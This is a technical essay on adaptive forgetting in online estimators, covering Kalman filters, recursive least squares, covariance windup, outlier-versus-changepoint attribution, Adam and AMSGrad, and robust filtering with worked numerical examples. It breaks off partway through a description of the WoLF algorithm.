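# Adaptive forgetting in online learning when the feedback is corrupted

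## How online learners forget, and why a surprising observation is ambiguous

An online learner updates its model after each observation or small batch, while the model is in use. Demand forecasters, tracking filters and recommendation systems commonly work this way. The feedback that drives each update may be a measurement, a label, a reward, a rating or the gradient of a loss. Many such methods assume that the process generating the data doesn't change. Real processes often drift, as when a mean temperature rises, or jump, as prices do after major news (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024, *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*). A learner that has to follow such a process must forget old data at some rate, and that rate also determines how much harm one false observation can do.

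A simple case shows most of the mechanism. A learner estimates a level, say the height of water in a tank, from noisy readings. Call the current estimate m and the new reading y. The learner applies the rule

m ← λm + (1−λ)y, which is the same as m ← m + (1−λ)(y − m).

The difference y − m is the prediction error. The factor that multiplies it, here 1−λ, is the gain, which sets how much the estimate changes for a given error. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is called the forgetting factor because each step multiplies the weight of every past reading by λ. Forecasters call this rule exponential smoothing. According to the review *exponential smoothing*, Brown presented it in 1956 for inventory demand, and Charles Holt independently developed a similar method in the same decade.

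With λ = 0.95, the newest reading has a weight of 5 percent. The effective memory, 1/(1−λ), is 20 readings, and the last 20 readings carry about 64 percent of the weight. A long memory averages out noise. At λ = 0.95 the variance of the estimate settles at 2.6 percent of the variance of a single reading, compared with 33 percent at λ = 0.5. But a long memory also makes the learner slow to follow a change. Ignoring noise, if the level jumps by 100 and stays there, the estimate needs 59 readings to come within 5 of the new level at λ = 0.95, and 5 readings at λ = 0.5. Stenlund and Gustafsson, in *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation*, call this compromise between noise attenuation and tracking speed fundamental in adaptive filtering.

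### Three ways to forget

Instead of discounting old readings by a forgetting factor, a learner can drop them entirely, with a sliding window or a reset. A window of 20 readings gives each a weight of 5 percent, so a false reading initially shifts the average as much as it would under λ = 0.95, but it leaves the average after 20 steps instead of fading. A reset discards all past readings at once. In one common version, which Duran-Martin and colleagues include in their catalogue, the learner tracks the number of steps since the last change of regime, and when that number returns to zero, the estimate and its uncertainty are reset to their initial values. Softer versions move both part of the way back toward those values at every step.

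The third way is covariance inflation. Here the learner carries a variance P along with its estimate, as a statement of how uncertain the estimate is, and enlarges P before the next reading arrives. The standard example is the Kalman filter, a recursive estimator for a hidden quantity that someone observes through noise. For a single level its update is

K = P/(P+R), m ← m + K(y − m), P ← (1−K)P,

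where R is the variance of the reading noise and K is the gain. A learner that is unsure of its estimate (large P) moves most of the way to the new reading, and one that is sure of it hardly moves. Every reading shrinks P. Without inflation the gain therefore falls roughly as one over the number of readings, as *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) derives, and the filter ends up nearly deaf to new data. Inflation prevents this by adding a process noise Q to P at each step, which amounts to a statement that the level itself may have moved since the last reading.

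### Discounting and inflation as one operation

The forgetting factor and the inflated covariance come from different traditions, one from least squares and the other from probability. In recursive least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model one observation at a time, they turn out to coincide. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) sets out the discounted version. The learner minimises a sum of squared errors in which an observation of age j has weight λ to the power j, and this leads to the recursion

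P⁻¹ ← λP⁻¹ + φᵀφ,

where φ holds the inputs. The inverse P⁻¹ measures how much information the learner has accumulated. Multiplying it by λ throws away a fraction 1−λ of that information before the new observation adds its own. But the inverse of λP⁻¹ is P/λ, and

P/λ = P + (1/λ − 1)P.

Dividing the covariance by λ is thus the same as adding process noise of size (1/λ − 1)P. At λ = 0.95 the added noise is 5.3 percent of P, and at λ = 0.5 it equals P, so the stated variance doubles. In the tank example, φ is always 1. With λ = 0.95 and R = 1, the information the learner retains, P⁻¹, settles at 1/(1−λ) = 20, which equals its effective memory, and the gain settles at 0.05.

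*Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) extends the correspondence to eight variants of recursive least squares by rewriting each as a Kalman filter with a particular process noise. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019) reaches the same result starting from the process noise. It shows that process noise of size αP multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by 1/(1+α), which equals λ when α = 1/λ − 1. The table gives four of Lai and Bernstein's forms.

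| Method | Process noise added at each step |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0 |
| Constant forgetting factor λ | (1/λ − 1)P |
| Variable forgetting factor λₖ | (1/λₖ − 1)P |
| Covariance resetting to a fixed P∞ | P∞ − P when the reset criterion is met, otherwise 0 |

The equivalence holds when the inflation is proportional to P. Many Kalman filters add a constant Q instead. For a single level, the difference disappears after a while because the gain settles at a constant value, given by K²/(1−K) = Q/R. A process noise of 0.26 percent of R gives a gain of 0.05. With several parameters, the two forms stay different because proportional inflation adds the most uncertainty where the learner is already most uncertain. Either way, someone has to choose the amount, and *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) lists a good choice of the added covariance among the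 conditions for such methods to work well.

### How surprise changes the gain

A fixed amount of forgetting works poorly for a process that changes little for long periods and then jumps. Adaptive forgetting is meant to give the learner a long memory while predictions are good and a short one when prediction errors are larger than expected. The idea is old, and *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting* (2020) cites a self-tuning regulator with variable forgetting factors from 1981.

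Lai and Bernstein use a rule of this kind that compares two running averages of the squared prediction error, one with an effective memory of 4 steps and one of 20. λ is 1 unless the short average exceeds the long one, in which case λ can fall as low as 0.5. They tried the rule in a simulation of a mass on a spring that sometimes hits a wall missing from the filter's model. After each of four collisions, λ dropped briefly and sharply, the stated variances rose, and the estimates of position and velocity were better than those of an ordinary Kalman filter. The readings carried only mild Gaussian noise, so every large surprise came from a real event. The experiment therefore shows the rule's benefit but could not have revealed its drawbacks.

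Other rules keep λ fixed and adapt the process noise Q. In a Sage–Husa filter, proposed in 1969, the new Q is a weighted mean of the old Q and a term that contains K² times the squared prediction error. Suppose R is 100, the gain has settled at 0.05, and the adaptation rate is one half. A false reading that is off by 100 then raises Q from about 0.26 to 12.6. That reading still enters at the old gain and moves the estimate by 5. The next reading enters at a gain of 0.15, so a second false reading of the same size would move the estimate by about 15. Rules of this type therefore raise the gain for the reading after the surprise, whereas the rule that Lai and Bernstein tested computes λ from the current error and applies it to the current reading.

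Stenlund and Gustafsson separate detecting a change from adapting to it. A detector adds up the prediction errors, subtracting a small allowance at each step, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The filter multiplies the relevant variance by ten only after an alarm. Moderate errors have to persist to trigger the alarm, but a single sufficiently extreme reading can also trigger it.

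In the tank example, suppose the level has not moved, the estimate is correct, and one reading comes in 100 too high. At λ = 0.95, the estimate moves by 5. If the learner reacts to the surprise by cutting λ to 0.5 for that step, the estimate moves by 50. Once λ is back at 0.95, each ordinary reading removes 5 percent of the remaining error. Since 0.95 to the power 45 is about 0.1, the learner needs about 45 ordinary steps to bring the error down to 5. Summed over all steps, the error is 1,000 with the cut and 100 without it.

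A rule that reacts to every large error would recover sooner. The next uncorrupted reading lies 50 below the estimate, so the rule cuts λ again and halves the error. But three quarters of the estimate now comes from two readings, one of them false. If the level had really jumped by 100, the first cut would have been right, leaving an error of 50 instead of 95 after one reading.

### The attribution problem

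Corruption is any feedback, accidental or deliberate, that does not come from the process the learner is meant to track. An outlier is a corrupted observation that carries no information about the observations after it. A changepoint is a moment when the process itself changes and stays changed. In forecasting, *A study of outliers in the exponential smoothing approach to forecasting* (Koehler, Snyder and colleagues, 2012) similarly distinguishes additive outliers, level shifts and transitory changes, which fall between the other two. All three may look identical at the first surprising reading, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

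Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, built a task in which they are identical. At an outlier and at a changepoint alike, the reading is a uniform draw from 0 to 100. Its probability is then the same under both explanations and cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(changepoint | reading) / P(outlier | reading) = H/p,

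where H is the rate of changepoints and p the rate of outliers. The reading may rule out ordinary noise, but it contributes nothing to the choice between the other two.

No update rule avoids this trade-off. Suppose a rule moves the estimate a fraction w of the way to a reading that is 100 away. If the reading was an outlier, the resulting error is 100w, and if it was a changepoint, the error is 100(1−w). The two always add up to 100. The learner can still choose w to suit how often each occurs, and the expected squared error is smallest at w = H/(H+p), where H is the rate of changepoints and p is the rate of outliers. If the rates are equal, the estimate should move half of the way, as it did with λ = 0.5 in the tank. If outliers are nine times as frequent as changepoints, it should move a tenth of the way. Adaptive forgetting that always cuts λ to 0.5 therefore depends on an assumption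 about these rates, which is usually unstated.

Instead of relying on prior rates, a learner can wait for the next reading. One of the comparison learners of Shinohara and colleagues, which receives the true rates, partly does both. After a jump of 100 with equal rates, it moves its estimate halfway and raises its stated variance to about 2,500. If both event rates are 1 percent and R is 100, a next reading near either the old or the new level then gets a weight of about 94 percent, so the second reading largely settles whether the level has changed. Their own method responds to the first surprising reading by computing and storing a candidate for faster forgetting, which it applies only if the next reading fits better with the candidate than without it.

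Waiting adds one more step of nearly full error after every real change, and it fails when false readings come in runs, as in a transitory change. A longer wait handles longer runs but adds more steps of error after each real change.

Ignoring large surprises altogether also relies on an assumption about how common outliers and genuine changes are. In *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams*, Fukushima, Nitanda and colleagues (2020) drop any update whose size exceeds a threshold, and they analyse how the threshold should relate to the step size. In the tank example, a threshold of 50 on the prediction error would remove the outlier, but it would also remove every reading after a genuine jump of 100, so the estimate would stay where it was.

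The strict form of the problem requires identical distributions, which Shinohara and colleagues imposed by design. In practice, the first reading sometimes helps, because a value above the rim of the tank, for example, cannot be a new water level.

### Kinds of corruption and kinds of error

How much prior rates and waiting can help depends on the source of the corruption. Random outliers are the mildest case. Fukushima and colleagues model them as a mixture, in which each observation comes from the true process with a fixed probability and from a noise distribution otherwise, regardless of the learner's state. Such outliers occur at a stable rate that a learner can estimate, and later readings tend to return to the old level.

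Waiting does not help a learner distinguish systematic bias from a real changepoint. If a sensor starts reading 10 too high and continues to do so, its readings look like a changepoint of 10 on the first day and on every later day. Faster forgetting only makes the learner adopt the bias sooner. Correcting the bias requires a second source, such as a reference sensor.

An adaptive attacker knows the rule and the current estimate when choosing each false reading. The attacker also sets the rate of outliers, so the prior is meaningless. The attacker can send a false reading when the gain is high, or send several in a row so that they look like a changepoint. Even a crude schedule works well against a rule that lowers λ after a surprising reading. If every twentieth reading is 100 too high, the average error at a constant λ of 0.95 is 5. If λ drops to 0.5 for each false reading and stays at 0.95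 otherwise, the average error rises to about 40.

An average error of 40 is bad but bounded. Divergence means that the estimation error grows without limit, which cannot happen in the tank while the readings stay within a fixed range. For any sequence of λ between 0 and 1, the estimate is a weighted average of its starting value and past readings, so it stays within the range they span. A large enough outlier can move the estimate arbitrarily far, but at λ = 0.95 the error then shrinks by 5 percent a step. Divergence can occur if the readings depend on the learner's errors, or if the learner has several parameters and the inputs stop carrying information about some of them. In the second case, repeated division by λ enlarges P without limit in the directions that lack information (covariance windup).

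## Stability proofs: when a forgetting estimator diverges

The tank's guarantee against divergence disappears once each reading also depends on an input. Suppose a learner models its readings as y = φᵀθ plus noise, where φ is a vector of inputs that it observes and θ is the vector of parameters that it estimates. Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor λ performs three operations for each reading:

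K = Pφ/(λ + φᵀPφ)

θ ← θ + K(y − φᵀθ)

P ← (P − KφᵀP)/λ

The matrix P holds the stated variances and covariances of the parameters, and the gain K is now a vector. KφᵀP is the uncertainty that the reading removes. For example, a reading with φ = (1, 1, 0) carries information only about the sum of the first two parameters, so it reduces uncertainty in that direction but not in independent ones. Dividing by λ, however, enlarges P in every direction.

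### Covariance windup

The inverse of P measures accumulated information. After t steps it equals λᵗP₀⁻¹ plus a discounted sum of the terms φφᵀ. If no input has a component along a unit vector v, the sum contributes nothing in that direction, and the information vᵀP⁻¹v shrinks as λᵗ. The stated variance vᵀPv is at least the reciprocal of that information, so it grows at least as fast as λ⁻ᵗ, a problem called covariance windup.

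The estimator's stated variance in a direction that receives no new data grows faster when λ is smaller. It doubles every 13.5 steps at λ = 0.95, every 69 steps at 0.99 and every 6,900 steps at 0.9999. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) report in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that users typically choose λ between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

The problem can occur even with one parameter. With λ = 0.95 and an input that is always 1, P settles at 1 − λ = 0.05. If the input then drops to 0 for 200 steps, the readings contain no information about the parameter, and P rises to 0.05/0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1,426. If the next input is φ = 0.1 and its reading is 10 too high, the gain is 142.6/(0.95 + 14.3) = 9.4, and the estimate moves by about 94. The same reading would have moved it by 0.05 before the input dropped to 0.

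As P grows, the gain approaches 1/φ. At that limit the estimator adopts the parameter value that fits the latest reading exactly, which here is 100 too high. A weaker input can produce an even larger gain, up to a maximum of ½√(P/λ) at φ = √(λ/P). After 200 silent steps that input is 0.026, and an error of 10 in the reading then moves the parameter estimate by 194. Because P has no upper bound, a reading error of fixed size can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

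How long the error lasts depends on the next inputs. A correct reading with φ = 1 would remove 99 percent of the error of 94, but the prediction made just before that reading would be off by the full 94. If the input returns to 0, the error stays.

### What persistent excitation guarantees

Persistent excitation prevents unlimited windup. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* defines it as the existence of a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, in every window of N steps, the sum of the terms φφᵀ is at least α times the identity matrix. This means every direction must receive a minimum amount of input in every window. Goel and colleagues prove that, for a constant λ below 1 and bounded inputs, P stays between two fixed positive bounds if and only if this condition holds.

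The upper bound on P can be very high even when the condition holds. For example, an input of 1 that arrives once every 201 steps, with zeros in between, satisfies the condition. At λ = 0.95, P still climbs to about 28,500 before each input, and the general formula of Goel and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 570,000. An estimator can therefore satisfy the condition and still be extremely sensitive most of the time.

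Bounded noise leads to bounded error under a longer list of conditions, which *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* sets out for a whole family of forgetting rules:

- Forgetting may only remove information, never add it.
- The covariance right after forgetting has a ceiling b, and P has a floor a above zero.
- The inputs are bounded and persistently exciting.
- The reading noise, any noise in the inputs, the true parameters and their change per step all have fixed limits.

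The estimation error then ends up within a fixed distance of zero from any starting point. If the learner observes its inputs exactly, that distance is

ε = ε*(δ_θ + b√β δ_y),

where δ_θ is the largest change of the parameters in one step, δ_y is the largest reading noise and β is the limit on φᵀφ. The factor ε* depends on a, b, α, β and N.

The proof makes no assumption about probabilities, so it covers even noise that an adversary picks reading by reading, provided that no reading error exceeds δ_y and the inputs remain informative. However, the bound can be loose. For a single parameter with λ = 0.95 and φ = 1, the formula gives an error of up to 9.6δ_y, but the true worst case is δ_y because the estimate is a weighted average of the readings. For windows longer than one step, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of b, so it becomes too loose to be useful well before excitation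 fails entirely.

The error bound is also linear in δ_y. To cover an outlier of 10,000, δ_y has to be at least 10,000, and the bound grows accordingly. Stability in this sense rules out divergence but does not limit the influence of an outlier.

The same framework covers a variable λ. With φ = 1 and a floor of 0.5 on λ, P cannot exceed 1, however large the prediction errors are, so adaptive forgetting does not cause divergence while excitation persists. Without excitation, it can make windup much faster, and corrupted readings can leave a parameter vulnerable even if they have nothing to do with it. Suppose a learner has two parameters and all recent inputs concern only the first. If outliers in those readings cut λ to 0.5 at ten steps, the stated variance of the second parameter rises by a factor of 1,024. With λ at 0.95, the same rise would take 135 steps.

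### What fails without it

Goel and colleagues show that, without noise, the prediction error still goes to zero when excitation is lost. In one of their examples, a first-order system receives a constant input, and the predictions become accurate even though the parameters settle at wrong values. An operator who watches only the prediction errors would see no problem. The parameter error doesn't grow either, because after t steps it equals λᵗP_tP₀⁻¹ times the initial error, and the shrinking factor λᵗ offsets the growth of P. This offset does not apply to new measurement errors.

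Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, simulated the noisy case with a model of wing rock, a rolling oscillation of aircraft with swept-back wings. The estimator tracked six parameters with λ = 0.99 at 100 steps per second. After about 60 seconds the motion had died down, and they added Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The estimation error diverged under ordinary exponential forgetting.

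It also diverged in a second run, which had no noise and lost its excitation after about 30 seconds. The offset just described would prevent this in exact arithmetic. But in the 7,000 steps from 30 to 100 seconds, P grows by a factor of around 10³⁰ in a silent direction, and ordinary computer arithmetic is accurate to only about 16 digits, so rounding errors are the likely cause. If they are, long enough windup makes an estimator diverge even when its feedback is uncorrupted.

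### Remedies that keep the covariance bounded

Directional forgetting removes old information only where new information replaces it. With R for the inverse of P, one version for scalar readings is

R ← R − (1−λ)Rφφᵀ R/(φᵀRφ) + φφᵀ.

If two parameters each start with 20 units of information and the input stays at (1, 0), the first entry of R falls to 19 at each step and returns to 20 when the new reading adds one unit. The second entry stays at 20, whereas under ordinary forgetting it would fall to 0.0007 in 200 steps.

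This rule handles very small inputs poorly. An input of 0.001 removes 5 percent of the old information in its direction and adds only a millionth of a unit. *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024), which can also process several readings at once, therefore filters the inputs first. At each step it breaks them into independent components and drops those smaller than √ε. It then splits R into a part that the remaining inputs cover and a part that they don't, multiplies only the covered part by λ, and adds the new information. The eigenvalues of P stay below (1−λ)/ε, or below their initial maximum if that is larger, even without persistent excitation. The proof that the parameter error is stable assumes noise-free readings.

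Lai and Bernstein found that users can choose a smaller λ with this method, because it no longer harms the estimate in directions with no new data. But when feedback is corrupted, a smaller λ also lets each outlier move the estimate further. At λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, each outlier moves the estimate halfway to the false value.

Shin and Lee keep uniform forgetting and add a small amount of artificial information in all directions at every step:

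R ← λR + φφᵀ + δI.

In a direction that the inputs do not excite, R then tends to δ/(1−λ) instead of zero. If R starts at or above that level, P never exceeds (1−λ)/δ, which equals 1 for the settings in their simulation. Their estimator stayed bounded under the noise that made ordinary forgetting diverge. After the parameters changed at 50 seconds, it also converged much faster than the two directional methods in their comparison. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* lists an algebraically equivalent rule called exponential resetting, in which the information returns to a chosen level when excitation stops, here δ/(1−λ).

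Under covariance resetting with no other forgetting between resets, P never exceeds the larger of its initial value and the reset value. If large prediction errors trigger the resets, however, an outlier raises the gain applied to itself. When resets are combined with ordinary forgetting and windup has already carried P above the reset value, a reset lowers P. This adds information that no reading supplied, so the conditions of the stability theorem no longer hold.

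Constant process noise also keeps P from growing exponentially, but P still has no upper bound. It grows by the same amount at each silent step, reaching about 0.58 after 200 steps, compared with 1,426 under a forgetting factor of 0.95.

The table compares these rules on one parameter that starts with P at or very close to 0.05. The outlier is 10 too high in each case. The last column is for the case where the parameter really changed during the silence, and shows how many correct readings with φ = 1 it takes to reduce the error to 5 percent.

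| Rule | Shift from outlier at φ = 1 | Shift from outlier at φ = 0.1 after 200 silent steps | Readings to learn a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor 0.95 | 0.5 | 94 | 1 |
| Constant process noise of 0.0026 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25 |
| Shin and Lee, λ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Directional forgetting or SIFt-RLS, λ = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 59 |
| One reset to P = 1 after a large error, otherwise no forgetting | 5 | 1.0 | 19 |

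Windup therefore also has a benefit. A parameter that nobody has observed for 200 steps may well have changed, and an estimator with a huge P learns the new value from one good reading. Directional forgetting protects best against the outlier but takes 59 readings to learn the change. Choosing a ceiling for P is another form of the attribution problem, because the choice depends on how likely a real change is compared with a false reading.

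These rules limit only windup, not the effect of an outlier as such. For a given input and a given P, the shift is proportional to the prediction error, so an outlier of 10,000 moves every estimate in the table 1,000 times as far. Limiting the influence of a single reading requires a nonlinear response to the error, such as robust weighting.

### Two-layered forgetting

Tsuruhara and Ito (2025), in *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation*, go further and replace lasting excitation with inputs that need to be informative only for a finite period. An inner layer stores a matrix Ω, the accumulated sum of normalised products φφᵀ, and a vector M, the corresponding sum of products φy, and applies directional forgetting to both. An outer layer runs ordinary recursive least squares with Ω in place of the input and M in place of the reading. Once the inputs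 have covered every direction, Ω keeps full rank, so the outer layer's input stays informative.

The parameter error then converges exponentially to zero for any outer λ between 0 and 1. Tsuruhara and Ito used an outer λ as low as 0.01 in a simulated mass-spring-damper system with a sine-wave input, and the method still tracked two abrupt parameter changes. Neither the proof nor the simulation includes noise.

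A weakness of this design is that M stores false readings along with true ones, and the outer layer reuses them at every step. In an example with one parameter, the input φ has long been 1 and the inner layer forgets 99 percent per step, as in the better of their simulations. A reading that is 10 too high moves the estimate by nearly 10 if it arrives with φ = 1. If it arrives with φ = 0.1 instead, the inner layer discards 99 percent of its stored information and replaces it with weak, false information. With no further input, the outer layer's estimate settles about 66 away from the true value within three steps and stays there until new input arrives. The method keeps P bounded, but for this outlier it does almost as badly as ordinary forgetting after 200 steps without input.

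### Repeated changepoints in ARCADE

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies forgetting only at suspected changepoints, so a period without feedback does not by itself cause windup. In this robot control system, a neural network, trained in advance and then frozen, turns the robot's state into features, and the method updates a linear model on those features after every observation. At a suspected changepoint, it multiplies the information P⁻¹ by a factor β² between 0 and 1.

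A series of suspected changepoints could still inflate the uncertainty repeatedly. Yadav and colleagues address this with a lemma that bounds the variance of the predictions by τ²r² + r²σ²/α, where τ² is the initial variance of the parameters, r the largest size of the feature vector and σ² the noise variance. The lemma assumes that between any two changepoints, every direction gains information at a rate of at least α per step. Each observation gives information about only one direction, so a segment with fewer observations than features cannot meet this assumption. False alarms in quick succession create such segments. With β² = 0.25, five false alarms multiply the stated variance by 1,024 in a direction about which the observations give no information.

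ARCADE can classify an outlier as a changepoint because it computes the changepoint probability from a single observation and has no separate category for outliers. With a noise variance of 1, a stated variance of 0.05, β² = 0.25 and a prior changepoint probability of 1 percent, a prediction error of 10 gets a changepoint probability of 78 percent, and an error of 20 gets nearly 100 percent. If ARCADE accepts the changepoint, the error of 10 moves the estimate by 1.7 instead of 0.5. It tracks several possible histories in parallel, so later observations can restore the weight of the history without a changepoint. ARCADE therefore limits windup when its assumption holds and can later reduce the effect of an outlier, but it gives no bound on that effect.

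In a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, Yadav and colleagues applied a sideways push and reduced the mass by 10 percent three times in 120 steps. The changepoint mechanism lowered the cumulative prediction error from 10.28 to 5.83. Each push coincided with a lasting change, so the experiment didn't test whether the method ignores surprises it should ignore. Using data from a real quadrotor flight, they also checked whether the inputs were informative. The best-covered direction had received only 12 to 13 times as much input as the worst-covered one. This is evidence that persistent excitation can hold in practice, at least during a one-minute flight with constant movement.

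### Worst-case energy gain

Bounding P is one way to judge robustness. *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm* (Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, 1996) instead uses the worst-case energy gain, which measures how much an estimator can amplify disturbances. This gain is the largest possible ratio of the total squared prediction error to the sum of the total squared noise and a term for the initial parameter error.

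Their subject was least mean squares (LMS), a simpler rule than recursive least squares. It has no P and uses a fixed step size μ:

θ ← θ + μφ(y − φᵀθ).

Let e be the difference between the true value of φᵀθ and the learner's prediction, v the noise in the reading, and D the squared distance of the estimate from the true parameters. If μφᵀφ ≤ 1, one update gives

D_new ≤ D + μ(v² − e²).

Summing over all steps shows that the total of e² is at most the total of v² plus D₀/μ. The energy gain of LMS is therefore at most 1 for any noise sequence. No other method can guarantee a smaller gain, because an adversary can choose v so that the reading equals the learner's prediction. The learner then sees no error and learns nothing, while its true error e has the same size as v at every step.

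Recursive least squares has no such guarantee. With λ = 1 and an input of 1, it computes a running average. Suppose the initial estimate is correct and the noise at step t is 1/√t, always with the same sign. The average of the first t noise terms is about 2/√t, so its square is about four times the square of the current noise, and the energy gain approaches 4. With forgetting and silent inputs, the gain has no upper bound. A single noisy reading at the most harmful input, followed by a prediction at φ = 1, gives a gain of at least P/(4λ), which is 375 after 200 silent steps at λ = 0.95.

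Recursive least squares still usually learns faster than LMS when the noise is random and the parameters are constant, because it adjusts its gain separately in each direction. The LMS guarantee also depends on the square of the corruption, so a single outlier of 1,000 adds a million to the squared prediction error it permits. Outliers can therefore still affect LMS, even though it remains stable.

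### Parameter drift and bursting

The energy bound restricts prediction errors, and the parameters themselves can still diverge. Ioannou and Sun give an example in their textbook *Robust Adaptive Control* (1996), using the continuous-time counterpart of LMS. The true parameter is 2, the input is (1+t)^(−1/2), and the disturbance in the readings is

(1+t)^(−1/4) × (5/4 − 2(1+t)^(−1/4)).

This disturbance never exceeds 0.75 in size and tends to zero. Starting from 1, the estimate equals (1+t)^(1/4). It passes the true value at t = 15, reaches 10 around t = 10,000 and grows without limit. The gain is constant, so windup does not cause this growth. The disturbance keeps pushing the estimate up, and the input fades too quickly to correct it. The growing parameter error has little effect on the predictions because it is multiplied by an ever smaller input. Engineers call this parameter drift. Keeping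 the estimate within a range known to contain the true value prevents the divergence, as does a weak pull towards a default value.

In adaptive control, the estimate also determines the next input, so drift in the estimate can end in a sudden oscillation, called bursting. A controller that works well holds its system steady, and a steady system provides little information about its parameters. The estimate then drifts until it makes the loop unstable. The resulting oscillation is highly informative, so the estimator quickly recovers good values, and the cycle can start again. Goel and colleagues note that persistent excitation is necessary to avoid bursting.

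A system with one unknown parameter, a, shows how an outlier can set off a burst. The next output is ay + u + w, where y is the current output, u the control input and w a disturbance. The controller sets u to −ây, where â is its estimate of a. Suppose the estimate is correct, λ is 0.95, and the output has stayed around 0.1 long enough for P to settle at 5. A single disturbance of 10 raises the output to 10, and the estimator attributes the jump to the parameter and moves â by 5. The controller then overcorrects, and the output swings to about −50. Because y was 10 before the swing, the new reading is informative enough to remove 99.8 percent of the parameter error, which ends the burst. Under a fixed controller with the correct parameter, the output would have reached 10 once, without the swing to −50.

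### Adam and AMSGrad

Most neural networks learn with gradient methods that carry no covariance matrix, but some of these also contain a forgetting rule. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, keeps a running average v of the squared gradient g for each parameter and divides its steps by the square root of that average:

v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g², x ← x − αg/√v.

Here α is the step size and x is the parameter. The full method also smooths g itself. β₂ is a forgetting factor, usually set to 0.999, which gives an effective memory of 1,000 steps. A large gradient raises v and makes the following steps smaller, which is the opposite of how adaptive forgetting responds to surprise.

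*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) showed that forgetting in v can make Adam converge to the worst possible point. Its example restricts x to values between −1 and 1. The gradient is C, a number above 2, at every third step and −1 at the other two. The gradients in each cycle sum to C − 2, which is positive, so the best value of x is −1. The example sets β₂ to 1/(1+C²) and does not smooth g.

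With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Once v settles into its cycle, it is 8.21 at the large gradient and 1.72 and 1.07 at the two small ones. The large gradient moves x down by 3α/√8.21 = 1.05α, and the small ones move it up by 0.76α and 0.97α, so x rises by 0.68α per cycle until it reaches 1. This happens because Adam divides the large gradient by roughly its own size, and little of that gradient remains in v when the small ones arrive.

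A longer memory solves this case. At β₂ = 0.999, v hardly varies within a cycle, so x moves the right way. But Reddi and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed β₂ in the usual setting, Adam fails on some problem where large gradients are rare enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*, object that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₂, whereas practitioners tune β₂ to a given problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam comes close to a stationary point if β₂ is large enough for the problem.

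Reddi and colleagues propose a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v seen so far. In the example with C = 3, the largest v stays at 8.21. The large gradient still moves x down by 1.05α, but the two small ones together move it up by only 0.70α, so x reaches −1.

AMSGrad relies on the large gradient being genuine. Suppose typical gradients have size 1, β₂ is 0.999, and one corrupted gradient of 10,000 arrives. In both methods, v jumps to about 100,000 and the divisor √v to 316. The division limits the corrupted step to about 32 times the size of an ordinary one, but all later steps shrink by a factor of 316. In Adam, v decays to about 2 after 11,500 steps, and learning returns to nearly its normal speed. AMSGrad keeps the maximum permanently, so a change that would have taken 1,000 steps takes 316,000. The parameters don't diverge, but the learner can hardly track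 anything for the rest of training unless gradient clipping or a similar limit is applied before the gradient enters v.

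## Bounded influence: updates that limit what one observation can do

Keeping P bounded stops windup, but the estimate still moves in proportion to the prediction error. An update has bounded influence if one observation, however extreme, can change the estimate only by a limited amount. This requires the gain to fall when the error becomes very large, whereas adaptive forgetting raises the gain.

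### The unbounded influence of an ordinary Kalman update

A Kalman filter's posterior for a level is a normal distribution with the estimate m as its mean and P as its variance. The posterior influence function measures how much one corrupted reading changes that distribution. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior given the true latest reading y and the posterior given a corrupted reading yᶜ in its place. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) calls a filter outlier-robust if the divergence has a finite upper bound over all possible values of yᶜ.

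For a single level, the influence function of the ordinary Kalman filter is

K²(y − yᶜ)²/(2P₊),

where P₊ is the variance after the update. The update of P doesn't depend on the reading, so the two beliefs differ only in their means, and the influence grows with the square of the corruption. Take P = 20 and R = 100, which give K = 1/6 and P₊ = 16.7. If the true reading equals the prediction and the corrupted one is 100 higher, the estimate moves by 16.7 and the influence is 8.3. If the corrupted reading is 1,000 higher, the estimate moves by 167 and the influence is 833. The only exception, which *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* states explicitly, is a reading that enters with zero gain.

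### How WoLF weights a reading

Duran-Martin and colleagues propose the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief by the likelihood of the new reading. WoLF first raises that likelihood to the power W², where the weight W lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the reading and its prediction. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is −(y − θ)²/(2R) plus a constant, so multiplying it by W² has the same effect as replacing R⁻¹ with W²R⁻¹. The filter therefore handles a surprising reading as if its noise variance were larger.

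For a single level, each step of the algorithm has six lines:

1. P ← P + Q adds the process noise.
2. e ← y − m computes the prediction error.
3. w ← W(y, m) computes the weight.
4. P⁻¹ ← P⁻¹ + w²/R adds the information in the reading, reduced by the weight.
5. K ← w²P/R computes the gain from the new P.
6. m ← m + Ke moves the estimate.

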